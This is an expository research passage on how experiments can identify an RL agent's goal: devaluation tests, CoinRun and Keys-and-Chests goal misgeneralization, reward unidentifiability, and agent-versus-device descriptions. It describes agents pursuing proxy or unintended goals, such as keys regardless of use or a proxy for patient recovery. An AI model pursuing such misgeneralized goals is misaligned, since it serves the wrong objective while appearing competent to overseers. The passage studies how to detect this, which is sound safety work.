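Separating features does not settle whether an agent that goes to a coin wherever it is has the coin as its goal or has a very flexible habit of approaching coins. A devaluation test addresses this question by changing the coin's value without moving the coin.

The rat learns during the experiment, whereas researchers usually test a trained network with its weights frozen. Suppose a tester attaches a penalty to the coins in CoinRun but changes nothing on the screen. The network has no memory and receives the same pictures, so it produces the same action probabilities as before. Its behaviour cannot show whether it is indifferent to the penalty, because it has received no information about it. Further training would convey the change, but would also alter the weights the tester wanted to examine.

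This test therefore works on a frozen network only if the network's inputs can show the change in value. They can in the grid-world version of Keys and Chests used in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, where the input marks every remaining key and chest and every key the agent is carrying. An agent that holds three keys when only three chests remain has enough information to tell that a fourth key is worthless. If it still goes out of its way for the fourth key, it is seeking keys regardless of what they are for.

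The network must also have had a chance to learn what the information implies. The ordinary training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so there were never surplus keys for the network to learn from. The rat, by contrast, had felt ill after eating the food. If an agent keeps collecting keys it can't use, this shows that its pursuit of keys does not depend on their use, but it does not show that the agent couldn't learn to tell useful keys from surplus ones.

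Crafter, the simplified Minecraft in which Naderi and colleagues studied a critic, would allow a fairer version of this test. The agent's inputs include its water supply, and in training it often came across water both when it needed to drink and when it did not. A tester could fill the supply and see whether the agent still heads for a nearby lake. If it goes only when the supply is low, its interest in the lake depends on how useful the water is at the time.

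For most objects, a tester would first have to teach the network a sign that the object is worthless, such as a cross painted on an empty parcel. That requires training levels in which a parcel is present but earns no reward. In those levels, "go to the parcel" and "get the reward" require different actions, so this training could change the goal that the test was meant to reveal.

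## How precisely can tests identify the concept a goal targets?

Tests can show which goal on a tester's list best fits an agent's behaviour, but they cannot rule out goals the tester left off the list. An agent that runs to the right-hand end of every CoinRun level could be trying to get the coin, move right or reach the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues add that it could be heading for a tall, left-facing wall. All four descriptions predict the same run through an ordinary level.

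### What each test removes

A test can only distinguish between descriptions of a goal that predict different behaviour in that test. "Reach the end" is too vague to predict behaviour in an altered level, because "the end" could mean the wall or the point furthest from the start. The table therefore uses the second meaning.

| Level | Get the coin | Reach a tall, left-facing wall | Get far from the start | Move right |
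|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Runs to the right-hand end | Runs to the right-hand end | Runs to the right-hand end | Runs to the right-hand end |
| Coin in the middle | Goes to the coin | Runs past the coin | Runs past the coin | Runs past the coin |
| No coin, permeable end wall | No clear prediction | Stops at the wall | Goes through the wall | Goes through the wall |
| Agent starts at the right-hand wall, coin at the far left | Goes left | Stays | Goes left | Stays |

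The moved coin counts against "get the coin", and the permeable wall, which the agent always went through, counts against "reach the wall". Neither experiment distinguishes moving right from getting far from the start. The backward level in the last row would do that, but it would not distinguish moving right from reaching the wall. A tester therefore needs a set of levels in which any two descriptions of the goal predict different behavior at least once.

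### Counting the candidates

Suppose an agent has learned to fetch a parcel that was always red, round, ticking and next to a wall. Its goal may require any one of these features or any combination of them, such as "red and round". Each feature is either required or not, which gives $2^4 = 16$ combinations. Excluding the one that requires nothing leaves 15 candidates.

Identifying the right one of 15 candidates takes at least four error-free yes-or-no tests, because three have only eight possible patterns of answers. Here four are enough. For each feature, the tester offers the agent a parcel that lacks only that feature. If the agent ignores the parcel that doesn't tick, its goal requires ticking. Together, the four answers identify the combination of features the goal requires.

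*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes the same limit in terms of information. If a hundred goals lead to only two observable behaviours, watching the agent reveals at most one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. Identifying one goal among the hundred takes at least seven such answers.

If the agent approaches all four incomplete parcels, its goal is not among the 15 candidates. It might want anything red or round, or anything with at least three of the features. This is realistic, because Brown and Young's agents had graded preferences that carried over to objects sharing only some features with their targets. If the goal can combine features with any mixture of "and" and "or", there are 166 candidates, and distinguishing them takes at least eight tests.

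Real tests also contain errors. If each answer is right 95 per cent of the time, all four are right only about 81 per cent of the time. Running each test three times and taking the majority answer raises that to about 97 per cent if the errors are random. Repetition does not help if the agent always fails to recognise a grey parcel.

The count includes only the features the tester thought of. A fifth feature would raise the number of candidates to 31 and the minimum number of tests to five. An overlooked feature could also mislead the tester. If painting the parcel grey also makes it less shiny, an agent that wants shiny things will seem to want red ones. Automated methods have the same limitation. The system described in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) infers an agent's desires, beliefs and goals from its path, but it cannot learn goals outside a predefined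 set.

### Two kinds of unidentifiability

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons why the answer may not be unique.

Representational unidentifiability arises when reward functions are equivalent for every choice the agent could face. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four squares lead to the same optimal behaviour as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. In general, the rewards $R$ and $\alpha R + c$ are equivalent for any positive number $\alpha$ and any constant $c$. No experiment can separate them, but this hardly matters, because they differ only in units and zero point. Amin and Singh also include an agent that gets the same reward everywhere, which no experiment can exclude because every behaviour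 is optimal for it.

Experimental unidentifiability arises when two reward functions would lead to different behaviour somewhere, but not in the situations tried so far. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square $x$. It may value only $x$, or it may also value a square $y$ that lies on the way. Moving the walls can reveal the difference. If the agent goes to $y$ when $y$ is four steps away and $x$ is eleven, it must value $y$ too. Similarly, the coin in ordinary CoinRun levels is always at the right-hand end, so more recordings of those levels would not show which of the two the agent values. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that several reward functions can fit even infinite data equally well.

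Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter with enough control can eliminate experimental unidentifiability quickly. The experimenter pairs off the squares and lets the agent either stay put or move to the other square in its pair. Each round halves the number of candidates for the most rewarding square, and the same procedure finds the least rewarding one. On each remaining square, the experimenter then lets the agent choose between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst squares. If the agent prefers its square to an even gamble, it must value that square above the midpoint between the best and the worst. Adjusting the odds narrows down the value. With 100 squares, seven rounds for the best, seven for the worst and seven for the gambles would place every value within 1 per cent of the range.

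This requires an experimenter who can send the agent from any square to any other. Someone who can only build walls has less control, but can still learn more from several mazes than from one. In Amin and Singh's simulations, with 100 squares and rewards of up to 10, even the best reconstruction of the rewards from a single maze had an average maximum error of more than 5.

### What identification assumes

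Arghal and colleagues list the assumptions under which experiments could in principle identify an agent's goal:

- The agent observes everything relevant about its situation.
- Having a goal means choosing the best possible actions for it.
- The agent generalises perfectly to new environments.
- The tester can design environments and watch the agent act in them.

They consider these assumptions unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. In one of their experiments, with a useless key in the grid, their language model still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it picked up the key in 17 per cent, and three quarters of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. An observer who assumed optimal choices would have to conclude that the model valued keys, though it may have been distracted or have expected a locked door.

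If the tester doesn't know how an agent falls short of optimal choices, even unlimited experiments may not be enough. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into a policy, mistakes included. They show that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function there is a planner such that

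$$p(R) = \pi$$

An agent that runs right may want to go right and be good at it, want to go left but always choose the worst action for doing so, or want nothing and follow a fixed rule. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help identify the right one, because reversing both the reward and the planner in the first explanation makes it hardly any longer, and the explanation with no reward can be simpler than the first.

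Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about human preferences. For a trained network, we have good reason to reject the hypothesis that it always does the opposite of what it wants, because training strengthened the actions that brought reward. But the network might still want the coin and recognise it only beside a wall, since an agent like that would also have earned full reward in training.

### Limits on predicting an agent with a world model

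An agent's behaviour in a new environment depends on its beliefs as well as its goal. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study an agent that chooses whatever its internal model of the world predicts will bring the most utility. Their main assumption, called grounding, is that this model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the familiar environment. They prove that the agent's behaviour there limits how strongly it can prefer one decision to another after a specified change to the environment. Sometimes these limits rule out a decision. Otherwise, at least two models fit everything the observer has seen but lead to different choices.

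Their example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, here called X and Y. Blood pressure has two levels, 0 and 1, and also affects recovery. The patients fall into five groups of equal size, but an observer cannot tell them apart and sees only how often each treatment works at each blood pressure level. Doctors now want to use the system for patients taking a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to level 1. The table shows two models the system might have.

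| Group | Usual level | Treatment that works now | Model 1, with the second drug | Model 2, with the second drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Y | Y | Y |
| 2 | 0 | Y | Neither | X |
| 3 | 0 | X | Y | X |
| 4 | 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | Y | X |

Both models match all the existing data, in which X works for 40 per cent of patients and Y for 60 per cent. With the second drug, model 1 predicts 20 per cent for X and 80 per cent for Y, so the system would choose Y. Model 2 predicts 80 per cent for X and 40 per cent for Y, so it would choose X.

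The models make the same predictions for groups 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already at level 1. Those groups give Y a lead of 0.2, because Y works for both and X for only one. Nobody has seen the other 60 per cent of patients at level 1, so they could change that lead by anything from −0.6 to +0.6. Y's expected lead is between −0.4 and 0.8, so the observer can't predict the system's choice. If 80 per cent of patients had already been at level 1 and had given Y a lead of 0.3, the remaining 20 per cent could not have reversed it, and the system would certainly choose Y.

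So far, the observer has known what the system is trying to maximize. Bellot and colleagues also consider a system that pursues its own proxy for recovery. If the proxy counts at least 90 per cent of actual recoveries as successes for every combination of treatment and blood pressure, they can guarantee only that Y's lead is between −0.64 and 0.82. If nothing links the proxy to recovery, the lead could be anywhere from −1 to 1.

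The same problem affects tests of goals. Two agents could both want the reward that comes with a coin, but have different beliefs about what happens at a wall with no coin, because their training never included such a wall. One might then stop at the wall and the other turn back, even though they have the same goal.

### Is there a goal at all?

A system's behaviour may not show whether it has a goal, let alone which one. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that several ways of attributing beliefs and goals to a system may predict its behaviour equally well, and that there may be no fact about which is right. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, ask whether describing a system as an agent or as a device explains its behaviour better. The first description specifies what the system optimizes, and the second gives a rule that turns its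 inputs into outputs.

A falling stone is easier to describe as a device than as something with a goal, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain the shape of its path. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way. For the network that chose moves in the Go program AlphaGo, "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of the network's weights, even if the network only reacts to the board.

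Langosco and colleagues' measure of competence is a version of this comparison. Its two averages over the possible explanations of a path $\tau$, or mixtures, are

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\, \eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\, \eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

where $R$ runs over possible reward functions, $d$ runs over possible devices, and each $\eta$ is the weight a candidate has before the observer sees the path. If agents and devices start out equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is

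$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}$$

The table gives the full results for Langosco and colleagues' scripted grid paths. Smaller numbers in the middle columns mean a better explanation.

| Path | $-\ln p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\ln p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the target in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
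| To the old position after the target has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random until it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| To the target wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Only the capability failure in the third row looks more like a device than an agent. The path to the old position scores as high as the path to the moved target, so a high score indicates that a path is goal-directed but not that the goal is the intended one. To identify the goal, the observer has to compare the individual reward functions in the agent mixture.

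The result also depends on which agents and devices are in the mixtures. The devices in this experiment responded only to the type of square in front of them and the direction of their last move. A device that also responded to its position could follow a separate rule for each square and reproduce any of the direct paths. Orseau and colleagues also tested a path that headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. When each agent had to keep a single goal, the device description scored 64.5 and the agent description 92.1, where lower is better. When agents could switch goals, their score improved to 30.3, and the test classified the path as an agent's.

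### Is moving right a goal or a habit?

Orseau and colleagues' comparison classified both running in circles and following walls as the behaviour of devices. The rule "turn right when there is a wall in front" explains the wall-follower's path more simply than a desire to avoid walls does. Similarly, "press right, and jump when something is in the way" might explain much of a CoinRun agent's behaviour. But such a rule has to be longer if the agent gets past more varied obstacles, and it then becomes more useful to say that the agent is trying to get further right.

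An agent that keeps moving right through a level might have the goal of being further right, or it might only have a habit of pressing right. Both descriptions predict the same moves when the path to the right is clear. They predict different moves when that path is a dead end and the only way past it begins with a few steps to the left. An agent with the goal should turn back and go round, while one with the habit should get stuck. Success in many such levels, with detours of different shapes, would be good evidence for the goal. Failure would be harder to interpret, because an agent whose training never required a step back might have the goal but not have learned to make detours.

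*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) suggests a broader criterion, the ability to combine a goal flexibly with new knowledge, which it treats as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. It adds that goals also combine with each other. Someone who wants to run a marathon and avoid injury can pursue both goals at once, which is different from averaging the two behaviours. In the CoinRun case, the new knowledge is the dead end, which the agent can learn about from the picture.
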